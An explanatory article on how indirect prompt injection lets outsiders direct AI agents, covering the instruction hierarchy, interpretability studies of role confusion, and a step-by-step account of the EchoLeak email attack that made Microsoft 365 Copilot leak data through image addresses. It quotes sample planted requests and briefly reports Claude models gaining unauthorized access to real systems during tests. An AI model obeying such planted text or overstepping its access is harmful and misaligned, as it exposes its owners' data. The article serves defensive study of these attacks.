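# How trust in retrieved documents and other agents' messages lets outsiders direct AI agents

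## What an agent reads and who may give it orders

An AI agent is a language model that plans and acts over several steps through tools such as email, a browser, a code runner or a cryptocurrency wallet. It works for one or more principals, the people or organizations entitled to give it instructions. These are usually the company that built the product and the person using it. The agent also reads a great deal of text that neither of them wrote. This includes retrieved content (web pages, emails, files, support tickets and the results of tool calls) and, in larger systems, messages from peer agents, which may be run by the same owner or a different one. An outsider is anyone who can put text where the agent will read it but is not entitled to instruct it.

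Sometimes an agent carries out a request that an outsider wrote. For example, the owner asks for a summary of the morning's email, and the agent forwards a confidential file because the sender of one email asked for it. The agent read the email as part of its job and acted on it with its owner's permissions, so the sender didn't need to steal a password or break into a server.

### The agent loop

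*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this reading and acting works in Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on a programmer's own computer. The software around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request and some standing instructions, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, a request to do something such as open a file. If the reply is a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model gives a final answer, and a single request can take hundreds of tool calls.

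Suppose an owner asks an assistant to find the plumber's latest invoice and put the due date in the calendar. The first prompt contains the product's instructions, a list of tools and the owner's request, and the model calls for a mail search. The second prompt adds the emails the search returned, and the model calls the calendar tool. The third adds the calendar's confirmation, and the model reports that the job is done. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, until the history grows so long that the software replaces it with a shorter version. So an email opened early on is still part of the input many steps later, when the agent may be working on something else.

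Each message in the prompt has a role tag that shows whether the text comes from the system, the user, the model itself or a tool. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, makes clear that the application sets these tags. The sender of an email therefore cannot simply label it as a message from the user. But a tag only shows where text was placed in the prompt, which doesn't reliably identify who wrote it. Codex, for example, uses the user's tag for what the user types, but also for standing instructions from several sources and a description of the working folder.

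The model then receives the tags and text as one long sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next token. David C's 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, stresses that nothing inside the model separates data from instructions. Any separation comes from what the model has learned about tags, layout and context.

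### Information, authority and identity

A text can contain information that an agent can use for a task without having any authority to set the task. Proof of who sent the text doesn't establish whether it contains such information or has that authority.

The plumber's invoice gives the agent an amount and a date, which it needs and can trust as much as it would those on any other invoice. The owner decides whether to pay. If the invoice also asks the reader to change the bank details on file, that request is information the agent can pass on. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models makes the same distinction. It defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act, and it classes documents, search results and tool results as inputs from outside that group. It says that when a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude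 should take into account that the email contains them but should not follow them directly.

Verifying who sent a message doesn't give the sender authority over the agent. The mail system may be able to prove that the invoice came from the plumber's account, but the plumber is still not a principal. Merely claiming to be a principal doesn't give a sender authority either. Anthropic, for example, wants Claude to be suspicious of unverified messages that purport to come from Anthropic.

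Two examples in the *Model Spec* show how an assistant can receive instructions that its user may not have intended, even when the request comes from the rightful user. In one, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for help drafting an email about it. The last line of the pasted text asks the assistant to search the user's mailbox for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The user sent that line, and it arrives under the user's tag, but the user probably never noticed it. OpenAI wants the model to write the draft and ask about the rest. In the other, a user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on the company wiki, which gives the page some of the user's authority. An intruder has altered the page, which now includes directions to switch off two-factor authentication. The user did delegate authority to the page, but to the version that existed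 before the intruder changed it. Provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from and what it has passed through, would help here. Without it, the model has to judge by whether the request looks like something an IT department would want.

An agent can also exceed its authority with no outsider involved, which is a different failure from obeying an outsider's text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such cases, in which Claude models under test gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations.

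### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The name "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted experiments with GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a text into French, and the text contained an order to ignore the task and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning to the instructions that the text might contain such tricks.

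A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and explained why the trick mattered. Developers were already building products that joined their fixed instructions to whatever a user typed, so any user could compete with the developer for control. That same week, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and strangers soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president.

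In these direct prompt injections, the person typing into the application wrote the hostile text. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) considered the case where that person is innocent and the hostile text comes from elsewhere, and named it indirect prompt injection. The attacker places instructions in content an agent will read, so that the agent acts on them as if a principal had given them. An attacker can leave the text on a web page or in a code repository for a search to fetch, email it to the target's assistant, or trick a user into copying and pasting it.

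The change of author matters because it changes whose permissions the attacker can use. Someone who types hostile text into a chatbot has only the access that the chatbot gives its users, whereas someone who plants text for another person's assistant needs no account on the system, and the assistant acts with its owner's access. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and on test applications they built. For instance, when a user opened the chat sidebar in the Edge browser, text on the current page could steer the model even if the user could not see it. These qualitative demonstrations showed that the attack was possible on the systems of early 2023, but did not establish how often it would succeed.

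Both kinds of injection resemble SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never runs the data as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 had concluded that it would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture. David C explains that a database treats commands and data as different kinds of thing, while a model only continues a text. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give less weight to instructions in data, or by marking the data more clearly. Neither method gives the guarantee that a parameterized query gives, and David C thinks it quite possible that nothing ever will.

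### The confused deputy

Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy when it is led to use its own permissions for someone who lacks them. A hotel porter who carries a master key to run errands for guests can be misused in the same way. A guest who is not staying in room 12 and cannot open its door gives the porter a note asking for the suitcase inside, and the porter unlocks the room and hands over the suitcase.

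*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the term with a "nearly true story" about a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file in which the compiler should save debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes, the compiler overwrote the bills. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from both the operators and the customer, with no way to keep the two separate.

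An assistant that reads its owner's mail is in the same position. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, imagines one called Marvin. The owner asks for a summary of recent emails, and in one of them a stranger asks Marvin to delete the whole mailbox. The stranger can only send an email, but Marvin can read, send and delete mail on the owner's behalf. If Marvin deletes the mailbox, every permission check succeeds, because Marvin is allowed to delete mail.

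Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler a separate token for each file that both identified the file and granted the right to write to it. The compiler would save the customer's notes using the token the customer had supplied, and a customer with no right to write to the billing file would have no token for it. This works because a programmer can find the line of code that saves the notes and decide whose authority it should use. A language model has no such line, because its decision to delete the mail depends on the whole prompt, and nothing in the resulting tool call shows whose words led to it. That is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker everything the agent's tools can do. Designs such as Google DeepMind's CaMeL try to enforce the separation of authority outside the model.

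The amount of harm therefore depends heavily on what the agent can do. Willison has since singled out one combination as especially dangerous: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. A stranger can get an agent with all three to find a secret and send it to them.

### The instruction hierarchy

The main rule developers teach their models in response is the instruction hierarchy, under which system instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in tool results. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took the idea from operating systems, which reserve their most powerful mode for trusted code. They argued that language model applications were treating every instruction as if it came from a trusted source, whoever had written it. They proposed that models should follow the more privileged instruction whenever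 two conflict.

OpenAI's version has more levels. Fixed rules that nobody can override come first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and defaults that are easily overridden. Tool results, quoted text, file attachments and images rank below all of these and have no authority. The model is supposed to follow every instruction that has authority, except those that conflict with a higher-level instruction or are replaced by a later one at the same level. It should follow an instruction inside a tool result only if someone with authority has delegated some of that authority to the source.

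The rule is harder to apply when users delegate some authority to what an agent reads, as they often do in ordinary work. A user who asks a coding assistant to add a feature expects it to respect the project's own instruction files. An owner who asks Marvin to update a to-do list from a colleague's latest email wants the requests in that email to have some effect. OpenAI asks the model to ignore instructions in tool results that are clearly unrelated to the task, to follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and to check with the user when an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage. In the remaining cases, the model should make its best guess and flag it prominently. These judgments depend on what the user would have wanted, and an outsider who knows the task can write a request that seems to belong to it.

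The hierarchy is behavior that a model learns in training, not a barrier like those in an operating system. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the *Model Spec*. In *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), 32 model configurations scored 69.6% on average when text from a tool conflicted with the user's instructions.

### Why messages from other agents are harder to classify

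The clear default is to give a web page no authority, and an agent that ignores every instruction on the page will usually still finish its task. But an agent that ignored every request from other agents would often be useless, since the reason for having several agents is to pass work between them.

Whether one agent may give another orders depends partly on how they are arranged. When an orchestrator agent hands out work to subagents, Anthropic treats the orchestrator as a principal for each subagent. What the subagents send back is information for the orchestrator, not instructions. An agent acting for somebody else, such as the other side in a negotiation, is not a principal, and Claude need not follow its instructions. OpenAI says subagents must also work within the limits the user agreed with the first agent, and must stop when told to.

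These rules establish who may instruct whom, but they do not show where a particular request began. Suppose a bookkeeping agent sends a payments agent the message "pay invoice 4471 today". The finance director may have asked for the payment, the bookkeeping agent may have misread a table and picked the wrong invoice, or it may have opened a fraudster's email, mistaken the demand in it for a genuine instruction and passed it on. The payments agent receives the same message in each case. Willison warned in 2023 that when one model's output becomes another's input, a hostile instruction can pass through the first to the second, so text from a model that has read untrusted material is itself untrusted.

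A compromised agent can also claim a false identity, or more permissions than it has, and an orchestrator may accept the claim without checking. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, which draws on a year of attacks by the company's own testers on working agents, calls this "inter-agent trust escalation" and lists it among seven new kinds of failure. Microsoft compares it to the confused deputy problem, with ordinary language causing the confusion, and recommends that agents in high-risk settings prove their identity cryptographically.

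Such proof would stop an impostor from posing as the bookkeeping agent, but it wouldn't help with the fraudster's email, because in that case the message really does come from the bookkeeping agent and has a valid signature.

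## Experiments on how a model decides whose text to obey

Developers add role tags so that a model can tell its user's words from the contents of a web page. An agent that relied on the tags could resist any planted instruction, even a new kind, because the instruction would be tagged as tool output. An agent could also resist by recognizing kinds of attack from its training, such as requests to upload a file of passwords, but this would fail against unfamiliar attacks. Both agents would do equally well on a test of familiar attacks. To tell them apart, researchers have measured what happens inside models and run large tests that change one cue at a time.

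### The role probe

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured which role a model internally assigns to each piece of text. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict a property of the text from these numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

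Ordinary conversations make poor training data for a role probe, because style and tag always go together in them. Text under the user tag reads like questions and requests, so a probe could score well by recognizing style and reveal nothing about the tags. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem as follows:

1. They collected passages of ordinary web text that contained no instructions.
2. They placed a copy of each passage inside each of five role tags: system, user, the model's private reasoning, the model's reply and tool output.
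3. They ran the copies through the model and recorded the hidden states.
4. They trained a probe to predict which tag enclosed each token. The words were the same under every tag, so the probe could only use the difference that the tag made.
5. They applied the finished probe to text whose style and tag disagreed.

The "Userness" of a token *t* with hidden state *h* is P(user | *h*), the probability that the probe assigns to the user role.

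In an early check on a short conversation about gardening, the probe gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average score of 85% for the reasoning role. These passages still scored 83% after the researchers removed every tag. The probe had only learned the effect of tags, so the style of the text must have had nearly the same effect on the hidden states.

In a test closer to a prompt injection, Ye and colleagues took 200 real conversations, moved the users' messages from user tags to tool tags, and ran them through four models with published weights. Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, whereas it would have fallen to about zero if the tags had determined it. The probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%. They call this role confusion, meaning that the model registers text as coming from whichever role it sounds like.

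They then tested whether Userness predicts what an agent does. They hid a request to send a private file to an outside server in web pages that the agent had to summarize. They worded the presentation of this request using 212 templates, some of which claimed that the user had written it. The setup they describe has no human approval step. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file 2% of the time when the request had the lowest Userness and 70% of the time when it had the highest. Templates that named the user as the author made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness.

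### Why a model would learn the wrong cue

There is a reliable way to track roles. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that the software marks the start of each message with a special token that outside text cannot contain. If someone types an imitation of the marker, the software converts it into ordinary tokens. A model therefore only has to find the last real marker and read the role beside it, which a two-layer network could do.

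In normal training data, the role marker, the layout and the style all indicate the same role. A model that relies on style gives the same answers as one that relies on the marker, so training does little to favor the marker. The answers differ only when someone writes text that imitates another role. Edelman and colleagues gave models conversations with misleading cues and asked who had sent a particular passage. Every model they tested made mistakes. Some relied more on the content of the passage and others more on the layout around it, so style is not the only cue that can mislead a model.

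### Does role confusion cause the obedience?

The rise from 2% to 70% shows that Userness predicts success, but it doesn't prove that the model obeys because it has mistaken the source. Ye and colleagues changed the wording around the request, and the wording could raise Userness and obedience separately. For example, a claim that the user wrote the request might persuade the model to obey even if the model doesn't mistake the source.

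Two results partly answer this. Among templates that all named the user as the author, higher Userness still went with higher attack success. The researchers also reworded an attack they had devised without changing its argument, and its success rate fell from 61% to 10%, so wording clearly has a causal effect. Testing whether that effect works through the model's internal representation of role requires changing the hidden state while keeping the text the same.

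In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied how a model decides whose text to obey, mainly using Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. They averaged the model's hidden states for text it was supposed to carry out and for text it was supposed to treat as data, and called the difference between the two averages the "role direction". They then took pairs of prompts, one asking for the weather and the other for a calculation, and replaced only the component of one prompt's hidden state along the role direction with that of the other. In layers 18 to 22, this switched the model's choice of tool in 82% to 98% of cases, while replacing everything except this component switched it in 4% to 7%. In layers 8 to 16, replacing this component never switched the tool, although a probe could read the role before the later layers.

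This is weaker evidence for a cause than it appears, because both prompts in each pair were genuine user requests. If the direction carried only the role, swapping it should have changed nothing. It evidently carries other information that affects the choice of tool.

Editing along the role direction cut attack success from 46% to 26% in simple, controlled tasks, but it made almost no difference on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while reading planted instructions. In the benchmark's Slack tasks, attack success stayed near its starting level of 34.6%. Yu and colleagues computed another direction by comparing runs in which the agent had obeyed the planted text with runs in which it had resisted, and editing along that direction lowered success to 21.2%. The same contrast appeared in Llama-3.1-8B. These results suggest that a signal of role only partly determines whether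 an attack succeeds. They do not refute role confusion, because Yu and colleagues' role direction separates instructions from data, while Ye and colleagues' probe separates one tag from another.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), of the security company Operant AI, reached a similar result in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* by comparing several internal signals. They adapted the role probe to two newer open-weight models and measured how strongly planted text registered as a system message. They scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a successful attack above a harmless text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The role probe scored 0.82 and 0.80, while a measure of how far the model's attention had moved from the original task scored 0.95 and 0.89. Role confusion therefore accompanies successful attacks in these two models as well, but it was not the best predictor of them.

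A signal can predict a model's decision almost perfectly and still be a poor means of changing it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied conflicts between system and user instructions in eight models, which followed the system in 10% to 96% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest rate. A probe applied just before it replied predicted with 97% accuracy which instruction it would follow. But in a smaller set of conflicts, pushing its hidden state along the direction that best separated the outcomes raised obedience to the system only from 13% to 16%. Pushing it along an average of four other directions raised obedience to 53%.

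The evidence so far supports the narrower version of Ye and colleagues' claim. Models are more likely to obey text that sounds like the user, and the probe helps predict when this will happen. Nobody has yet shown that the signal the probe detects makes an agent act.

### Order, role and label

A system message usually comes first, has the system tag and reads like a policy. When a model ignores it, any of these features could be responsible. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) separated these features by keeping each instruction's wording fixed and changing only how it reached the model.

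Agents running on Claude Opus 5 wrote the 1,080 scenarios from a guide, and the researchers reviewed them. Each scenario had a task and up to five conflicting instructions, which came from the operator, the repository's configuration, the user, a tool result and a note saved from an earlier session. In one scenario, each source asked for a different naming style for data fields, and Qwen3-8B followed the tool result. The team ran 14 open-weight models, most of them both with and without a reasoning step, for a total of 26 combinations. A program scored all 1,887,356 replies by checking which instruction each had followed. The percentages below count only "decided" replies, those that followed one of the competing instructions.

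Order had a large effect. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time. When the instructions were in separate messages, models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time, and in 16 of the 26 combinations they usually followed the later one. Benchmarks that put both instructions in one message may therefore be a poor guide to how agents behave, because agents encounter conflicting instructions spread across many messages.

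The system tag gave less protection than the hierarchy implies. When an operator's instruction at the start of the conversation conflicted with later lines, the Qwen 3 models followed the operator's instruction 6% to 17% of the time, and the Qwen 3.5 models 12% to 42%. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to follow the hierarchy, followed the operator's instruction 63% and 76% of the time. That training is a likely reason for the difference, but the families also use different chat formats.

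In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the model obeyed the operator's text less often when it was in a real system message than when it was in a user message with a label naming the operator. The difference appeared in all 26 combinations and ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. The chat formats also put the tool descriptions in the system message, and their proximity may have made the model less likely to follow the instruction. The drop did not appear in formatting tasks, where the model had no task tools.

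The comparison between user and tool is the most relevant to indirect prompt injection. Qwen3-14B without reasoning followed the user's instruction in 53% of decided replies, gpt-oss-120b in 69%, and Qwen3.5-2B with reasoning in 79%. The test used both orders, so a model that treated the two sources equally would score about 50%. These models favor the user but still often follow the tool result. However, the tool in this test reads a configuration, where an instruction is less out of place than in a stranger's email. The instructions were also short and harmless, so the figures are not attack success rates.

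A search for fixed phrases found that at most 2.92% of decided replies to two-way conflicts flagged the conflict or hedged. The search could miss unusual wording, but a user reading one of these replies will rarely learn that the agent followed someone else's instruction.

### Which planted instructions get through

McCauley and colleagues tested models with planted instructions that were clearly unauthorized, and found large differences between them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% for following the user's instructions over conflicting text from tools, while Qwen 3 235B scored 5.4%. A high score when users were the source of the conflict did not guarantee a high score when tools were. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% when users challenged the system's instructions but 61.2% when tool results conflicted with the user's.

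The results also depended on what the planted instructions were. The models averaged 80% when the instructions were to disclose information, 50% when they were to change the language or format of the answer, and 45% when they were to misreport what the tool had returned.

This pattern fits the idea that models resist attacks by recognizing familiar ones. A model that gave tool results no authority would ignore a request to add a line of text as reliably as a request to leak a record. A model might also grant a formatting request because it seems harmless, but that wouldn't explain why so many models misreported the facts.

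Ye and colleagues think relying on familiar attacks has a drawback even when it works. An agent that becomes suspicious of all uploads will also refuse uploads its owner wants, because it cannot limit its suspicion to text from outside.

Warning models about the danger helps some much more than others. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that stating the instruction hierarchy in the prompt helped little in an earlier benchmark, IHEval. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, a detailed warning about tool results raised Grok 4.20's score from 31% to 89%, but Nova 2 Lite's only from 32% to 35%.

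### Claims that a source is verified

An outsider may not need to give an agent an order if the agent will believe a false statement. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions, then repeated the questions with a short note saying that a verified source gave a particular wrong answer. Seven of the models switched to that answer on 45% to 88% of the questions they had first answered correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception. In the open-weight models, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and a "verified" source the most, so the note's claim to authority mattered as well as its presence.

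In most of the models, the verified source had more influence than a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer. The two kinds of influence also seem to work differently inside the model. In three open-weight models, Kumar and Chopra removed the part of the hidden state associated with a source's endorsement, and agreement with the wrong source fell by about 64 to 78 percentage points. Removing the part associated with a user's endorsement lowered that agreement by at most 11 points. Training a model not to agree too readily with its user may therefore leave it just as likely to accept a document's claims.

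*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) found a related split in Llama-3.1-8B. Conflicts between system and user instructions produced different internal patterns from social conflicts, such as those between a majority and a minority of professionals. The model sided with the majority much more reliably than with the system message. Zeng tried to use the pattern from the majority cases to strengthen obedience to the system message, but this made the model follow instructions more closely regardless of who gave them.

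The instruction hierarchy does not solve this problem, because it ranks instructions and does not determine which facts are true. An agent could refuse an instruction in an invoice to pay at once and still accept the invoice's false statement that the supplier has a new bank account. Kumar and Chopra tested only the model's answers, not whether a false belief of this kind changes what an agent does next.

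### Training on the hierarchy

Wallace and colleagues began hierarchy training in 2024 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used generated examples of conflicting instructions and also taught the model to follow lower-ranked requests that did not conflict. The trained model followed the hierarchy better and was harder to attack with prompt injection.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe a more recent version of this training from OpenAI, designed to avoid several problems. A model can fail an exercise because the task is hard rather than because it chose the wrong instruction. If another model grades the answers, the trained model may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. The trained model may also learn to refuse anything that looks suspicious.

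Their exercises are therefore simple enough for a short program to grade. A high-ranking instruction might require the model to answer in a certain data format or include the word "kiwi". During training, an attacking model writes a lower-ranking message meant to make the model break this rule. The attacker tries several versions against the current model and keeps revising them, so the attacks get harder as the model improves. The program then checks the reply and rewards the model if it followed the rule. Some exercises contain harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that is not secret, and refusing them counts as a failure.

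Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way, and its average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. They also hired 127 people to attack the model and revise their attempts as they went. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before training and 11.7% afterwards, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model. Having the model also review its own replies for violations lowered this to 7.1%.

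The people attacked the same type of exercise that the model was trained on, so 11.7% is not an estimate for an agent with access to someone's email. Training raised the model's score on fixed tests of prompt injection from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal set, but only from 88% to 91% on the public CyberSecEval 2 set. When the researchers trained an attacking model against the finished model, the attacker's success rate started low and gradually climbed. Training also made the model's replies in ordinary chats compare slightly less well with those of an older OpenAI model.

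The rule behind the training is precise enough to write down. Start with all possible replies, and call this set B₀. Then go down the ranking from system to developer to user to tool. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions at level *i*, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

The model follows instructions from each lower level unless doing so would break a rule from a higher one. Read literally, this does not rule out a typical prompt injection. If the owner asks for a summary of an email and the email contains a request to forward a file, the agent can do both without conflict. To block the request, the model also needs a rule that tool results have no authority of their own, and it has to recognize which text came from a tool. Role confusion interferes with that recognition.

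Training a model to resist one false cue can leave it vulnerable to another. When Edelman and colleagues trained a small experimental model to ignore text that imitated the style of another role, it became more vulnerable to text that imitated the layout of a message. Training Qwen3.5-27B to resist imitations of content did not protect it against imitations of layout.

### From open models to the strongest closed ones

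Probing requires access to a model's hidden states, so outside researchers can probe only models with published weights. Ye and colleagues probed models with 20 billion to 120 billion parameters, and Yu and colleagues edited even smaller models. Outsiders mostly have to study closed models through their behavior.

In McCauley and colleagues' tests of planted instructions, closed models did better on average than open-weight models, scoring 79% to their 56%. But Edelman and colleagues found that several closed models could still mistake planted text for their user's words. They compared how often a model carried out a task when the request came from the user and when it came from text in a tool result that imitated the user. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the tasks for the user and 29.7% for the planted text. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 49.8% and 47.8%. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the largest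 difference, at 65.5% and 43.2%.

A model may refuse a task for reasons unrelated to its source, which is why the comparison with the user's own requests matters. Claude Opus 5 refused or failed most of these tasks, but no more often when the request came from a tool than when it came from the user. Edelman and colleagues let the planted text contain any characters, whereas some products filter or alter characters that could imitate the structure of a conversation. Their results therefore apply more to the models themselves than to finished products.

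Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score on McCauley and colleagues' benchmark is compatible with this, because the benchmark builds its planted instructions from fixed templates. A model can pass all of them without reliably tracking where text comes from. The two teams also tested different versions of Claude.

Some evidence comes from closed models too. According to Edelman and colleagues, Anthropic uses linear probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5, so that model's hidden states must contain a usable signal. Kumar and Chopra's notes about verified sources changed the answers of two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The effects of order in closed models are less certain. Laddha and colleagues limit their conclusions to the three open-weight families they tested, because companies that host closed models add system prompts and process inputs in ways that outsiders cannot see.

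## The EchoLeak email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

In the experiments above, researchers put the competing text into the model's input themselves. An outsider attacking a company has to get it there some other way. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security reported that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, send a company's confidential data to an outside server. The employee who received the email did not have to open it, click a link or approve anything.

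The firm called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025) described it for the firm's research team, Aim Labs, in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. *EchoLeak*, a later case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), analyzed the public record without repeating the attack.

### How the email reached Copilot

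When an employee asks a question, Copilot first searches that person's mailbox, stored files and Teams chats, as well as the company's internal SharePoint sites. It puts the passages that seem most relevant into the prompt, and the model writes an answer from the question and the passages. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

Only employees can use a company's Copilot, but an outsider can add text to the mailbox it searches by emailing an employee. Reddy and Gujral assume that the hostile email is plain text with no malicious attachment, and that the company's spam filter lets it through.

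The email can then sit unread until a search finds it. Suppose an employee asks Copilot how much parental leave the company offers. The search finds the company's policy and an outsider's email that discusses parental leave and contains instructions. The email's text is now in the prompt, even though the employee has never seen it. In Aim Labs' demonstration, Copilot retrieved the hostile email in response to questions on various topics.

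Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim does nothing with the hostile message. The victim still has to use Copilot, but that condition is easily met in a company that has bought it for its staff. Reddy and Gujral say over 10,000 businesses were using Copilot by mid-2024.

### Why relevance does not depend on the author

Microsoft does not publish the details of Copilot's search engine. Ravia assumes, for the sake of explanation, that it works like many other RAG systems. In these, a program called an embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that passages on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. It does the same to the employee's question. The software then compares the question's vector *q* with each passage's vector *d*, usually by computing the cosine of the angle between them:

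similarity(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

Here *q* · *d* is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the two lists, and ‖*q*‖ and ‖*d*‖ are the lengths of the vectors. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The software puts the highest-scoring passages into the prompt.

Suppose the company's leave policy scores 0.82 for the question about parental leave, the outsider's email scores 0.79, and the software takes the top five passages. If few other documents discuss leave, both are selected. The formula measures how closely a passage matches the subject of the question, so an outsider can get a high score by writing about that subject. It doesn't take into account who wrote the passage, whether the author works for the company or whether anyone has checked the text.

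If retrieval selects documents by relevance alone, an outsider can get text into the prompt by emailing an employee about a subject the employee is likely to ask about. The outsider doesn't need to know the exact question, because staff at most companies have questions about leave, expenses and joining the company. A designer could also make retrieval consider the author, for instance by excluding mail from unknown senders.

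### Internal and external documents in one search

Copilot could retrieve only what the employee using it was allowed to read, so it would not show a junior employee the board's private files. But this rule did not limit whose writing could influence an answer. The employee was allowed to read both the leave policy and the outsider's email, so Copilot could retrieve both.

Employees have reason to assume a second boundary, between text written by colleagues and text written by outsiders. Outsiders cannot normally edit a company's internal sites or post in its private chats, so text there usually comes from a colleague. Anyone with an employee's address can send them email, but an employee who opens a stranger's message can see who sent it and judge it accordingly. A search that covers mailboxes as well as internal sites and chats mixes strangers' text with the company's own, so an employee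 who asks about internal policy can get an answer based partly on a stranger's email.

Ravia calls the result an "LLM scope violation," meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. It is a form of the confused deputy problem.

Reddy and Gujral propose restoring the boundary by sorting sources into levels of trust. Copilot would answer from internal sources by default and include external ones only when the user asked for them. They argue, without having run experiments, that EchoLeak would fail by design if Copilot never used email from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects.

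Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that the separation might also make Copilot miss relevant information. For example, a salesperson who asks whether the company can meet a client's latest request needs an answer that draws on both the client's email and the internal price list. Sorting text by where it is stored would also be unreliable. If an employee saves a supplier's document to a shared folder, the outsider's text is now among the internal files, and only a record of its origin would show that it came from outside.

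### What Copilot could reveal

An attacker could obtain anything in the model's context, meaning all the text the model was given to write its answer. According to Ravia, this included the entire chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched from the company's data, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organization. The attacker would get only what had entered that conversation, not every file the employee could open. The attacker did not need to know what the context contained, because the email could tell the model to pick out the most sensitive information.

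Copilot could not send email on its own, so Aim Labs extracted the information through images in Copilot's answers. When an answer contains an image stored on another server, the browser automatically requests the image from its address. The address can include extra text, which whoever runs the server can read in the server's records. If the model writes confidential data into the address, displaying the answer sends the data to that server.

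Microsoft had a safeguard at each stage, and all of them failed:

| Stage | Safeguard | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email enters the prompt | A classifier trained to detect planted instructions | Keep hostile text away from the model | Did not flag the email |
| The model writes an outside address into its answer | A filter on links and images | Remove addresses outside the company | Missed some forms of address |
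| The browser requests the image | A list of approved sites, known as a content security policy | Block requests to unknown servers | An approved Microsoft service relayed the request |
| The employee reads the answer | References to the documents used | Show where the answer came from | Copilot did not mention the email |

The first failure is the hardest to repair. The email read like instructions for the employee and did not mention an AI system. A classifier that blocked every email containing a request would also block much of a company's ordinary mail. Ravia adds that planted instructions can be written in any language or tone and on any subject, and that good examples for training a classifier are scarce. By contrast, the filter and the list of approved sites were ordinary code, and Microsoft could fix the specific gaps in them.

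The disclosure did not investigate why the model, which Ravia identifies as OpenAI's GPT-4, obeyed the email. Role confusion is a plausible explanation. Alternatively, the model may have recognized the text as an email and carried out the request anyway, because helping an employee deal with requests is part of an assistant's job.

None of the safeguards required a person's approval. Copilot was only answering a question, which doesn't seem to need approval, and the transfer happened when the browser displayed the answer. Reddy and Gujral say the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image or link. Aim Labs knew of no setting that a company's administrators could have used to prevent the attack.

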